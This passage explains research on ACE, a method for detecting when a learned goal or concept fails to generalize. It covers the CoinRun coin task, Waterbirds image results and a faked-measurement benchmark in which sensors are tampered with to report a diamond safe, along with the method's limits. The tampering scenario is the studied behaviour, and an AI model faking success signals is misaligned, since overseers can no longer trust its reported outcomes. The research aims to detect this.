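In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) then tried the approach on an agent with a goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, an ordinary agent ran right and picked it up in 59 percent of levels, hardly more than the 56 percent for a program that just moved right at random.

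The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and formed two hypotheses about what it had been rewarded for. A person looked at a picture of a situation that scored highly under each hypothesis and chose the coin. After more training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 72 percent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, without a person's answer, got it in 65 percent. Even a crude compromise between possible goals can therefore be better than pursuing the wrong one. But these two goals rarely conflict badly, because an agent can usually collect the coin and then run right.

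The 2025 tests used harder images from Waterbirds, a collection in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. With only the birds labelled, a detector trained the ordinary way identified them correctly 84.7 percent of the time, but only 51.1 percent of the time for the combination of bird and background it found hardest. ACE reached 92.8 and 70.9 percent, and its other detector recognised the background 90.7 percent of the time. These figures are for a minimum share of disagreement of 50 percent. The setting matters a lot, since at 10 percent ACE identified only 53.9 percent of the hardest combination. The researchers can estimate the minimum share by watching for a jump in the loss, but they call their rule somewhat ad hoc.

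In the test with faked measurements, ACE came within 1 percentage point of the best method on the diamond task, although it couldn't use traces of failed tampering. On the stories, it did worse than that method but much better than simpler methods. This is ACE's most relevant result for an AGI, because the difference between "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" is close to the difference between flourishing and the appearance of flourishing. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and none was deliberately deceptive.

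Daniels and colleagues also warn that the detectors may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that with methods of this kind, choosing the second-best learning algorithm can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Adding more also makes the search harder, because the number of ways the detectors can disagree grows from 2 with two detectors to 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 with ten.

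In all these tests, somebody knew the right answer. The person who looked at the two pictures from CoinRun, for example, knew that the goal was the coin. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. When Einstein's relativity showed that Newton's concepts failed, for example, there was essentially one way to rebuild them. The concept of flourishing may well have several successors. If two detectors disagree about whether people who have merged their brains with computers are flourishing, engineers can supply a label, but they would first have to decide for themselves whether such people are flourishing.
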